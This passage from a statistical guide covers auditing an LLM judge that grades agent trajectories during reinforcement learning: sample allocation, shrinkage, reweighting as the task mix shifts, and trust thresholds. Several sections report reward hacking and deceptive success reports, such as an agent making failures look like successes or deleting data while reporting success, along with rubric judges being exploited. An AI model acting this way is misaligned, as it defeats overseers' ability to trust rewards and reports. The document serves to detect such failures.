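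**Power allocation**, which the statistician Michael Bankier proposed in 1988, moves part of the way towards equal precision for every type. Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, give the formula as

$$n_h \;\propto\; X_h^{\,q}\,\mathrm{CV}_h,$$

where $X_h$ measures the size of the stratum and the coefficient of variation $\mathrm{CV}_h$ is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The table takes $X_h$ to be the number of judge errors in the type. Setting $q$ to 1 then reproduces Neyman allocation, and a smaller $q$ reduces the influence of size. The choice of $q$ is a judgment about how much the small types matter, and the formula can't settle it.

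A simpler version leaves out the variances and sets $n_h$ proportional to a power of the stratum's size. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, found it nearly as efficient as their optimal allocation under certain conditions. In the invented example, allocating in proportion to the square roots of the trajectory counts gives 212, 167, 122, 68 and 31 audits, almost the same as Bankier's formula, without guessing error rates. The halfway split in the table, a form of compromise proposed by Costa, Satorra and Ventura, doesn't require error rates either.

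Auditors can decide how precise each estimate must be and find the smallest audit that achieves it, rather than starting from a fixed budget. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou, 2012) does this by nonlinear programming, with a tolerance for each stratum and another for the whole population. In the invented example, standard errors of at most 5 points for each type and 1.2 points overall require exactly the 600 audits available. Tightening the limit for each type to 4 points raises the total to 676. If the assumed error rates are about right, developers can see how many audits their precision targets require before auditing begins.

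Choudhry and his co-authors set their tolerances on the coefficient of variation, which suits retail sales better than judge errors. With a 20% tolerance, coding's 4% error rate would have to be estimated with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, which would take nearly 600 audits. Database administration, with its higher error rate, would need about 100. Absolute tolerances avoid spending most of the audit budget on the task type where the judge is most accurate.

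Allocation rules can give the smallest stratum very different sample sizes. Keto and Pahkinen divided a sample of 112 flats among 14 Finnish housing districts. The smallest district, Porvoo, got 2 flats under Neyman allocation, 6 under power allocation and 20 under the precision-target method. The precision-target method gave Porvoo so many because floor area, used as a proxy for the unknown prices, varied more relative to its average there than in any other district.

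When a task type is tiny, auditors can read every trajectory in it. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) calls a group sampled in full a take-all stratum. Reading all 50 trajectories of the hypothetical sixth type would determine its error rate for that period and raise the overall standard error only from 1.13 to 1.18 points. Reading all 500 database trajectories would leave 100 audits for the other types and raise the overall standard error to 2.7 points.

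### Merging types and borrowing strength

Merging a rare task type with a larger one requires fewer audits but gives no separate estimate for the rare type. Choi and colleagues merged neighbouring confidence bins until each held at least 25 answers. An audit manager merging task types has to decide which ones are alike, because task types lack the natural order that makes neighbouring confidence bins likely to resemble each other.

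In the invented example, merging database administration with coding because both involve terminal commands would give the merged type an error rate of 4.3%, which would lead readers to think, wrongly, that the judge is reliable on database work. Merging it with research reports would give 28.3%, which is too high for database work but less dangerous. The overall estimate stays unbiased in both cases. Merging makes most sense when the judge sees the same sort of evidence for both types and an earlier audit found similar error rates. The original labels should stay in the log so that a later audit can separate the types again.

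A hierarchical model keeps the types separate but lets them share information. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the best-known version in 1979, for estimating incomes in small American communities. It combines a type's own estimate $\hat p_h$ with a prediction $m_h$ based on the other types:

$$\tilde p_h=\gamma_h\,\hat p_h+(1-\gamma_h)\,m_h,\qquad \gamma_h=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_h}.$$

Here $v_h$ is the sampling variance of the type's own estimate, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true error rates around the predictions. A type with few audits has a large $v_h$, so its estimate moves most of the way to the prediction, a movement statisticians call **shrinkage**.

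In the invented example, assume the model predicts a 15% error rate for every type and $\tau$ is 10 points, both close to the actual pattern. Database administration has nine audits, so $v_h$ is 0.16/9 = 0.0178, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.01/0.0278 = 0.36. If the audits find two errors, or 22%, the shrunken estimate is 0.36 × 22% + 0.64 × 15%, which is 17.6%. Over repeated samples, the shrunken estimate's typical distance from the true 20% is 5.8 points, compared with 13.3 for the raw estimate. Reaching that accuracy without the model would take about 48 audits.

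Now suppose the judge is wrong on half of the database trajectories, and the nine audits find five errors. The raw estimate is 56%. The sampling variance is now 0.0274, so $\gamma_h$ is 0.27 and the shrunken estimate is 26%. Research reports, with 15 errors in 50 audits, also shrink to 26%, from 30%. The two types now have the same estimate, even though the judge is wrong on half of the database trajectories. When the true error rate is 50%, the shrunken estimate is typically off by about 26 percentage points, compared with 17 for the raw estimate.

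Publishing the raw estimate beside the shrunken one would help, but nine audits are too few for a reliable warning. The exact interval for five errors in nine audits is 21% to 86%. This includes the shrunken estimate of 26%, so the data do not clearly contradict the model. With 60 audits and 30 errors, the shrunken estimate would be 40%. A minimum number of audits per type therefore makes the model safer, and the model can't replace it. Five types are also too few to estimate $\tau^2$ well. If auditors underestimate it, the estimate for every rare type moves even closer to the average.

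Keto and Pahkinen saw both effects in the Finnish data, using a related model that predicted prices from floor area. One allocation designed for the model sampled no flats in Porvoo, yet the typical error there was 8.1%, compared with 10.1% under the precision-target allocation, which sampled 20. Porvoo's average price was close to the national one, while Helsinki's was more than three times as high. Helsinki's error was 22.7% with seven sampled flats and fell to 12.7% under an allocation that sampled 21.

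### A test with 48 cells

The shortage of data gets worse when auditors divide trajectories by several features at once. Ameur and colleagues wanted to estimate an agent's true success rate from a judge's verdicts. They sorted simulated trajectories into 48 cells, using four lengths, four task families and three levels of tool use. One method used a separate set of human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each cell, then corrected the verdicts accordingly. For cells with fewer than five labelled successes or fewer than five labelled failures, it used error rates pooled across cells instead.

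| Human labels | Share of the agent's trajectories in covered cells | Mean absolute error, cell by cell |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 |

Six hundred labels average 12.5 per cell, but most trajectories fall in a few cells. In many cells, the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Even with eight times as many labels, a fifth of the agent's trajectories were still in poorly covered cells.

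The alternative was to audit a random 12% of the agent's own trajectories and use the results to correct a model's predictions. Its mean absolute error was 1.8 to 2.0 points throughout. Random auditing doesn't require knowing the judge's error rate in every cell. It samples mistakes in proportion to how often they occur in the agent's work, and only their average matters for the overall success rate.

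Ameur and colleagues did not report the total number of trajectories behind the 12%, so the test doesn't show that the random audit used fewer labels. In the invented example, 12% would be 6,000 audits, ten times the budget. Developers also can't infer from a good overall estimate how the judge performs in any one cell. Auditors who need to know that should choose a few groups they care about and set a minimum number of audits for each, instead of making a cell for every combination of features in the log.

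### Types with no audits

Sometimes nobody can audit a task type, perhaps because the only qualified specialist is unavailable. Its error rate could then be anything from 0% to 100%, so it could contribute anything from zero to its stratum weight to the overall rate. If the auditors in the invented example read no database trajectories and knew the other four error rates exactly, the overall rate would lie between 9.52% and 10.52%. If they also read no research reports, the range would widen to between 8.02% and 14.02%, and more audits of coding tasks couldn't narrow it.

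Ameur and colleagues describe a case where a fifth of an agent's trajectories fall in strata without usable labels. The labelled trajectories contribute 44.5 points to the success rate, so the rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short trajectories gave 43.1%, below the possible range. A limit based on other knowledge can narrow the range, but someone has to justify it. For example, if specialists are confident that the judge is wrong on at most half of database trajectories, the range for the overall error rate narrows from 1 point wide to 0.5.

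Choi and colleagues calculate the range of possible overall rates given the audited labels, assuming nothing about the unread outputs. With 600 of 50,000 trajectories audited, that range is 98.8 percentage points wide. Random selection within a stratum makes it possible to estimate the stratum's rate with a standard error of about one point, but a stratum with no audited trajectories gets no such estimate.

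Some task types may be missing from the log's list of categories. If 600 random audits turn up no example of an unlisted type that was named in advance, the zero-error formula gives an upper bound of 0.5% on its share of the trajectories. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) covers the harder case of bounding many unseen outcomes at once, where the bound must account for the number of possible outcomes.

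### Rare types with severe consequences

Weighting types by frequency treats every wrong verdict as equally harmful. Wrongly accepting a coding exercise may teach the agent a sloppy habit, but wrongly accepting a database task may teach it that deleting a customer's records counts as success. Auditors of insurance claims face a similar problem, because a few claims can account for much of the money. *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007) rejects allocation by number of claims because it does not meet the audit's goals, and instead sets the precision required in each stratum according to the size of its claims.

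To apply the idea to a judge, let $L_h$ be the harm from one wrong verdict in stratum $h$. The allocation that best estimates total harm is

$$n_h\;\propto\;L_h\,W_h\,S_h .$$

If an error in database administration is 20 times as harmful as any other error, that task type gets 136 audits instead of 9, and the standard error of the overall error rate rises to 1.26 points. The factor of 20 is a guess about relative harm, and people will disagree about it. Developers should choose it before the audit, because choosing it afterwards would let them favour types that happened to look good.

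Even this allocation is designed to estimate an average, so it can easily miss a single wrong acceptance that could do serious damage. Suppose exactly one of the 500 database trajectories is a disaster that the judge accepted. A random sample of 120 has a 24% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% requires 475 audits.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the evidence in a clean result by comparing its probability under two candidate failure rates. A run of 520 clean trials is about 14 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. In the second comparison, a single observed failure would be stronger evidence than the clean record. By the same calculation, 120 clean database audits are only 1.8 times as probable at an error rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

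For such rare errors, a more discriminating test is more useful than a larger sample. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test exposes a problem in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so one clean result multiplies the odds that a system is safe by nine. If unsafe systems instead failed 0.1% of trials and safe ones 0.05%, the same shift would take about 4,400 clean trials. Developers could write database trajectories in which the agent destroys data and reports success, then check whether the judge accepts them. This would show whether the judge misses that kind of failure, but not how often the agent produces it.

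Developers can also have people read every database trajectory the judge accepts before the training algorithm uses the reward. At an acceptance rate of 60%, this requires 300 audits per period, half the budget in the invented example. The readers catch wrong acceptances before they affect the agent, except for those they miss. Developers can check for wrong rejections with a smaller random sample of the rejected trajectories.

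## Updating the audit as training changes the tasks and the agent

An audit covers the trajectories from one period, and training soon replaces them with different ones. The judge's overall error rate can then change for three reasons. The **task mix** (the set of stratum weights) can shift, the agent can start to behave differently within a task type, which makes its work harder or easier to grade, or the developers can replace the judge or edit its prompt. Old audits stay useful after a shift in the task mix, and after a change of judge if the new judge regrades the same trajectories. When the agent's behaviour changes, the auditors need to audit new trajectories.

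### What moves the task mix

Planned curricula can change the mix of tasks abruptly. *CrossEnv* (2026) trains tool-using agents on business tasks in four stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage uses tasks that span two software environments, the second uses three or more, the third crosses several business domains, and the fourth adds interaction with a user. *CrossEnv* checks results with programs, but if it used a judge, an audit from the third stage would contain none of the user interaction added in the fourth.

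*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), one of NVIDIA's reports on its open models, describes training on 21 environments at once. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from such a broad run and trained it further as a reasoning specialist. The new mix was 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive programming. A language model judged the science and mathematics answers, so it supplied the rewards on about 95% of the problems. During the broad run, NVIDIA raised the maximum response length from 80,000 to 128,000 tokens, which matters because some judges do worse on long trajectories.

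Stratum weights can also stay constant while the tasks change. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), every batch had a fixed ratio of domains, but the tasks within each domain became steadily harder. When progress levelled off, the developers remeasured every task's difficulty with the best checkpoint and built a new curriculum. Auditors who stratified by domain and watched only the weights would have missed the changes in difficulty.

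Filtering changes the task mix as a side effect. *DAPO* (2025) proposed dropping tasks on which all attempts pass or all fail, and drawing more tasks until the batch is full. If such a filter removed 70% of the coding groups and 40% of all others in the invented example, coding would fall from 48% to 32% of the trajectories that update the agent, even though the task list stayed the same. The judge's verdicts determine which groups the filter removes, so a new judge would change this mix too. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes a filter that skips a task before any attempts if the agent succeeded on every attempt in the last few passes through the data.

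The share of uninformative groups can vary widely from one update to the next. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and found that this share averaged 42% but ranged from about 10% to 90%. Auditors who weight by the trajectories that remain after filtering should therefore average the weights over many updates.

### Reweighting old audits

Suppose a new curriculum in the invented example greatly increases the share of research report and database administration tasks, while the judge's error rate on each task type stays the same.

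| Task type (invented) | Old share | New share | Judge error rate | New contribution | Old audits | Fresh Neyman quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 48% | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points | 204 | 109 |
| Web navigation | 30% | 30% | 15% | 4.5 | 233 | 199 |
| Office documents | 16% | 15% | 10% | 1.5 | 104 | 84 |
| Research reports | 5% | 20% | 30% | 6.0 | 50 | 171 |
| Database administration | 1% | 5% | 20% | 1.0 | 9 | 37 |
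| All | 100% | 100% | | 14.2 | 600 | 600 |

The overall error rate rises from 9.72% to 14.2%, although the judge's error rate has not risen on any task type. The auditors can estimate the new overall rate without reading more trajectories by putting the new weights $W'_h$ into the stratified estimate and keeping the old error rate for each type.

If the old audits followed the Neyman allocation, this estimate has a standard error of 1.73 percentage points. A fresh Neyman allocation of 600 audits would give 1.32 points, so the reweighted audits are about as informative as 350 fresh ones. More than half of the variance comes from research reports, where 50 old audits now represent a fifth of all trajectories. Adding 67 audits of research reports and 16 of database administration lowers the standard error to 1.32 points, the same as the fresh allocation, with 83 new audits instead of 600.

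Reweighting old audits depends on the error rate within each task type staying the same. If the error rate on research reports rises from 30% to 40%, the true overall rate becomes 16.2%, but the reweighted estimate still centres on 14.2% and its confidence interval does not account for the change. A larger set of old audits would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Once the auditors have new audits, they can divide the rise from 9.72% to 16.2% into a part due to the mix and a part due to the errors. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955, for comparing rates between populations with different compositions. With primes marking the new period,

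$$p'-p=\sum_h (W'_h-W_h)\,\frac{p_h+p'_h}{2}\;+\;\sum_h (p'_h-p_h)\,\frac{W_h+W'_h}{2}.$$

In the example, the first sum is 5.23 points and the second is 1.25, which together make the full rise of 6.48. Kitagawa's split uses averages to avoid an arbitrary choice of order, so it falls halfway between the results of the two possible orders. Changing the mix first and the error rate second would assign 4.48 and 2.00 points to the two causes, and the reverse order would assign 5.98 and 0.50.

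The result also depends on the strata. If a curriculum makes research tasks harder without adding more of them, and the auditors don't stratify by difficulty, the effect appears entirely in the error part. The auditors might then blame the judge for a change that the developers made to the tasks.

The error part is also hard to measure precisely. With 50 old and 171 new audits of research reports, the estimated difference between the two periods has a standard error of 7.5 points. A real rise of 10 points would produce a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it with 80% probability, the auditors would need about 350 such audits in each period.

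### When errors change within a task type

A judge's error rate can change even if the judge treats successes and failures exactly as before. Suppose it accepts half of the failed research reports and rejects a tenth of the successful ones. When the agent succeeds on 50% of these tasks, the error rate is 30%. If the tasks get harder and the agent succeeds on only 25%, the error rate rises to 40%. Auditors can recognise this case if they record the false positive and false negative rates separately, because both stay constant.

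A change in the kind of failure is more worrying. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and check each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On the same set of mathematics problems, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models carried an early mistake through consistently to a plausible but wrong answer.

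These were different models, and one agent may not follow the same path as it improves. But suppose an agent did, with its success rate rising from 40% to 80% while the judge wrongly rejected 5% of successes throughout. The judge's overall error rate would barely change, from 21.2% to 20.6%, but its false positive rate would rise from 32% to 83% and Youden's J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which the sign of J at each moment determines whether the agent improves or gets worse. The paper notes that the error rates may drift during training. A J averaged over a whole run could therefore hide a late period when the judge had almost stopped distinguishing success from failure.

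Direct evidence from training runs is limited, and most of it uses stronger models as the reference instead of people. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions while a judge marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 updates, they compared the judge with a panel of three stronger models on 300 test questions. They looked at criteria the judge had begun to credit since the previous check. With a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits on medical questions at first and 65% by the end. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

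Part of that rise could come from the model running out of real improvements, since wrong credits would make up a larger share of new credits if there were fewer correct ones. But the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The reward from the weak judge kept rising, so it would have given the developers no warning.

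The problem took longer to appear in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025). At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o grade the new answers. One small verifier had performed well on fixed test data, and its rewards matched GPT-4o's for about 450 updates. The two sets of rewards then diverged, and training eventually collapsed.

A verifier with a lower initial error rate can still lead to worse training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared two verifiers that wrongly accepted numerical answers near the correct one. One accepted near misses both above and below the correct answer, while the other accepted them on only one side, so its initial false positive rate was lower. The one-sided verifier led to worse training, apparently because it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

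Other judges have remained reliable during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a judge that gives the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then left it unchanged while a small model trained on its scores for 100 updates. Over 25,600 answers, the average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, with no sign that the model was learning to inflate it. Similarly, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that when the reward came from unit tests, which are programs that check code, the amount going to wrong programs stayed flat throughout training.

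Agnihotri and Kapoor found that the judge stayed calibrated as the model changed, but not when the tasks changed. When they trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the judge's average score was 28% and the true accuracy was 17%. Their run of 100 updates was also too short to rule out the kind of failure that *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports after 450. The judge's errors do not always drift during training, but nobody can yet predict from an initial audit whether they will. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training.

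### Replacing the judge

The old human verdicts remain valid when the developers switch to a new judge, because those verdicts concern the trajectories. The developers can run the new judge on the 600 audited trajectories and count its errors without further human review. Comparing both judges on the same trajectories is also more precise than comparing them on two separate samples. The original stratum weights or selection probabilities still apply.

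If the developers used the audited trajectories to train the new judge or write its prompt, the judge will look better on them than it really is, so the developers should hold some out. The old trajectories also come from an agent that learned from the old judge, so they can't show what the agent will do once it starts learning from the new one. The developers should therefore audit new trajectories soon after the switch.

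A small set of audited trajectories is worth regrading regularly, even if nobody has announced a change to the judge. The trajectories are fixed, so any clear shift in the verdicts must come from the judge, for instance because the hosting company has updated the model.

### Reusing error rates on a later agent

Developers who know the judge's sensitivity and specificity often use them to correct its acceptance rate. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of trajectories, and earlier audits put its sensitivity at $s_0$ and its specificity at $t_0$, the corrected success rate is

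$$\hat\theta=\frac{a+t_0-1}{s_0+t_0-1}.$$

The denominator is Youden's J. The correction is right if the two rates still hold. Ameur and colleagues derive how far it is off when they don't. Let $\theta$ be the agent's true success rate, and let $s^\ast$ and $t^\ast$ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this agent's trajectories. With enough data, the estimate settles at $\theta+B$, where

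$$B=\frac{\theta\,(s^\ast-s_0)+(1-\theta)\,(t_0-t^\ast)}{s_0+t_0-1}.$$

This is the **transport bias**, the error from applying rates measured on one set of trajectories to another. The derivation assumes that the judge responds to the trajectory and its outcome, not to the agent's identity. The bias can still arise under this assumption because different agents produce different trajectories.

The judge in the two-by-two table has a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.842. Suppose a later version of the agent truly succeeds on 70% of tasks, but its failures are more convincing and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.60. The judge then accepts 73.0% of the trajectories. Correcting this figure with the original rates gives 80.2%, which is 10.2 points too high and further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Dividing by J enlarges any error in the rates, especially for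 weak judges.

This problem also affects comparisons between checkpoints. The apparent gain is the true gain plus the change in bias, so developers could see steady progress in an agent that was only getting better at making its failures look like successes. Averaging several calls to the same judge does not reliably fix this. On trajectories that the judge usually gets wrong, a majority vote is wrong even more often, which can increase the bias.

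In the AgentRewardBench reanalysis that Ameur and colleagues cite, applying rates measured on the other agents to the agent left out gave biases from −18.6 to +9.7 points. In their own benchmark, they simulated four agents 250 times and gave the correction the exact error rates for the calibration trajectories, so any failure had to come from transport.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Largest bias | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
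|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates reused for every agent | 16.8 points | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
| Fresh audits, equal chances | 2.3 | under 0.3 | 93.9% |
| Fresh audits, chances based on uncertainty | 2.1 | under 0.3 | 95.0% |

The reused rates never ranked the four agents correctly, while fresh audits gave nearly unbiased estimates. The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and its designers could make the agents differ as much as they liked, so real errors may be smaller. The comparison between the methods is therefore more informative than the size of the errors.

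The fresh audits used the weighted estimate described earlier, which combines predictions with randomly selected audits. For the judge error rate over $N$ trajectories, it is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(e_i-m_i)\right].$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the probability that trajectory $i$ would be drawn for audit, $R_i$ is 1 if it was drawn and 0 otherwise, $e_i$ is 1 if the judge was wrong and 0 otherwise, and $m_i$ is a prediction of $e_i$ made without using that audit. When the task mix shifts, the auditors can change the probabilities for new trajectories. The estimate stays unbiased because it uses the probability each trajectory had at the time of its draw.

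Old audits can also be used safely in the formula, to make the predictions $m_i$. Suppose the old audits predict an error rate of 30% on research reports, but the judge is now wrong on 40%. The second term adds the 10-point difference on average, whereas reweighting would use the old rates as if they were current. The predictions help most if they distinguish between trajectories of the same type, for instance by length or verdict.

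### Checking the results repeatedly

Auditors who follow a training run will want to check the error rate often and stop auditing once it seems clear. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals aren't designed for this, because their 95% coverage applies to a single sample size chosen in advance. The estimate fluctuates as data accumulate, so if the auditors recompute the interval after every audit, each check is another chance for it to miss the true value. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 trajectories and recomputed the interval after each trajectory. The ordinary intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the streams.

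A **confidence sequence** is a series of intervals, one for each look at the data, designed so that all of them contain the true value. In the same test, all the intervals contained it in 99.5% of the streams. For each candidate value of the rate, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Each interval contains the candidates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20. The auditors can therefore check the results and stop whenever they like, and use earlier results to choose the next audit probabilities.

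The tradeoff is a wider interval. A low minimum chance of audit widens it further, because a single audited trajectory can then carry a very large weight, and the gambler has to place small bets to avoid ruin.

The guarantee also requires a single, fixed error rate for the sequence to contain, and there isn't one while the agent is learning. Suppose the judge is wrong on 30% of research reports in the first half of a run and 40% in the second, with equal numbers of audits in each half. The sequence would tend to narrow around 35%, which was never the error rate. Ameur and colleagues therefore restrict the method to one frozen agent on independently drawn tasks. The method suits the audit of a saved checkpoint, as long as the auditors don't read several attempts at the same task.

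Auditors can still use one-sided bets as an alarm while the agent changes, by testing the claim that the error rate has *never* exceeded some limit. For research reports with a limit of 30%, they start with a capital of 1, multiply it by 4/3 after each judge error, and multiply it by 6/7 after each correct verdict. At an error rate of exactly 30%, the expected multiplier is 0.3 × 4/3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 1, and at lower rates it is less than 1. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 20. If the rate never exceeds 30%, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however the agent changes. If the rate is 40% from the start, the alarm takes about 130 audits on average. It takes longer if a period of low error rates has first reduced the capital, so the auditors may reset the capital to 1 at each checkpoint and accept a separate false alarm risk of up to 5% each time.

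Separate audits at successive checkpoints need a simpler adjustment. With 20 independent audits and ordinary 95% intervals, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval excludes the true value it estimates. Using 99.75% intervals reduces that chance to about 5% but makes each interval about 54% wider.

### A schedule for re-auditing

A reasonable schedule combines audits at fixed checkpoints with a small random sample in between, and adds audits when something changes. In the invented example, with the new mix and 600 audits for each period of 50,000 trajectories, the auditors might do 450 at the checkpoint and use the other 150 for the random sample between checkpoints.

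The **checkpoint audit** uses a frozen copy of the agent and tasks drawn from the current mix, with one attempt per task. A Neyman allocation of 450 audits gives a standard error of 1.52 points for the overall rate, and audit floors for the rare types would raise it somewhat. The first audit should come before training starts, as a baseline, and another should cover the final agent. It also helps to keep some tasks out of training and have each checkpoint attempt them. Because these tasks stay the same, a change in the judge's error rate on them must come from the agent or the judge. Regrading the fixed trajectories shows whether the judge changed.

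In the **continuous sample**, every new trajectory has a small, known chance of being audited. If 150 audits are spread in proportion to the new task mix, the resulting estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the sample would miss the two-point rise from research reports in the example. It would probably catch an agent that had learned to fool the judge on a tenth of all trajectories, a problem that could otherwise continue until the next checkpoint. Without an audit floor, a problem confined to database administration could still go unnoticed, because only seven or eight of the audits would fall there and the kind of alarm just described needs far more data.

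A panel of stronger models can check the judge far more often than people can; Mahmoud and colleagues ran such a comparison every 25 updates. In their tests, individual panel members agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. But the panel may share some of the judge's blind spots, so it is better used to trigger human audits than to replace them.

Several events should trigger an audit before the next checkpoint:

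- The developers add an environment, change a task filter, raise the length limit, or replace the judge. The auditors then draw new trajectories from the affected types.
- The new stratum weights make the reweighted estimate much less precise than a fresh allocation would be. The auditors can calculate this from the logs and top up the types that have grown.
- The judge's acceptance rate, the length of trajectories or the number of tool calls moves sharply within a type. Each can change for good reasons, including real improvement.
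- The judge's rewards keep rising while performance on a fixed test does not.

*VeriFine* (2026), which trains models for embodied reasoning, uses a version of the last trigger. It measures progress on a fixed set of tasks with a separate judge built from human annotations. When progress stalls and the training judge's rewards no longer match that progress, the system collects outputs from the newest model for review, choosing cases where the training judge was uncertain or inconsistent, or where its verdict mattered most. These cases help repair the judge, but estimating its error rate still requires a random sample.

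Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a trigger that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the marking criteria visible, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers with the criteria hidden. The closer this probability was to the one with the criteria visible, the more the model had absorbed the criteria. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving partway through training, within 100 updates of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The test covered four runs on written answers, and nobody has shown that the trigger works for agents.

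Triggered audits tend to fall in periods with high error rates, so a simple average over all audits would overstate the error rate for the run. The auditors should estimate the error rate separately for each period and weight each estimate by the number of trajectories in that period.

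## Deciding on which task types the judge can be trusted

Developers have to decide, for each task type, whether to keep using the judge's verdicts to supply rewards. Besides estimating the judge's error rate, someone has to set a limit on it and say how sure the auditors must be that the judge stays within that limit. If people make these choices after seeing the results, they can justify almost any decision.

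### Fixing the rule before the audit

The right rule depends on how the developers will use the judge's verdicts. To compare two versions of an agent, they need a judge whose errors are similar for both. If they use the verdicts as rewards, the judge must accept successes much more often than it accepts failures. In the invented example, suppose the developers agree on a simple rule that they will keep the judge's rewards for a task type until the next checkpoint if the judge's error rate on that type is below 12%.

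Comparing the estimated error rate with the 12% threshold is too lenient. If the true rate is exactly 12%, the estimate falls below 12% about half the time, however many audits there are. Under a stricter rule, the developers trust the judge on a task type if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is below 12%, do not trust it if the lower bound is above 12%, and otherwise record the type as undecided. With a one-sided 95% upper bound, they have at most a 5% chance of mistakenly trusting the judge on a type whose true rate is 12% or more. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests a language model's failure rate in the same way. Its null hypothesis is that the rate is at or above the limit, and it controls the risk of wrongly concluding that the rate is below the limit when it is exactly at the limit, where that risk is greatest.

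Undecided results will be common. To have an 80% chance of deciding correctly on each task type, the auditors would need about 26 audits of research reports, 76 of coding, 119 of database administration, 775 of web navigation and 1,550 of office documents. So 221 audits would probably settle the first three types, but the whole budget of 600 would not be enough for either of the others.

Some of those undecided cases don't matter much, because a judge with an error rate of 11% is hardly better than one with 13%. In *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints*, Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues (2026) allow for this with an **indifference zone**, a range around the threshold in which either decision counts as correct. They define the zone using odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With a threshold of 12% and an odds ratio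 of 1.5, the zone runs from 8.3% to 17.0%. In the invented example, the procedure then has to decide correctly on coding, research reports and database administration, and either decision is acceptable for the other two task types. An odds ratio of 1.2 narrows the zone to between 10.2% and 14.1%, which leaves all five types outside it.

Developers may also want a fallback threshold, such as 16% for task types where mistakes do little harm. Kim and colleagues allow several thresholds at once, using the same observations for all of them. They prove that the error guarantee holds for thresholds listed before sampling starts, but offer only heuristics that worked in experiments for thresholds added after the first decisions. Developers should therefore include any fallback in the original plan.

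### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of its attempts at some task type. A judge that accepts everything has an error rate of 5%, well below 12%. But its true positive rate and false positive rate are both 100%, so Youden's J is zero. Every attempt at a task gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. The judge in the earlier illustration of research reports accepted half of the failures and rejected a tenth of the successes. Its error rate was 30%, but its J was 0.4, so good reports still received higher rewards on average than bad ones.

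Choi and colleagues found the same problem among real models. They had eight models check one another's exam answers, which gave 56 pairs of a checker and a model being checked. For each pair, Choi and colleagues calculated a **label efficiency**. This is the number of human labels needed to measure the model's accuracy directly, divided by the number needed to calibrate the checker and use its corrected verdicts instead, for the same precision. A value below 1 means that the evaluators would do better to ignore the checker. If $\theta$ is the model's true accuracy, $s$ the checker's true positive rate and $\alpha$ its false positive rate, the label efficiency is

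$$\eta=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-\theta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right]^2}.$$

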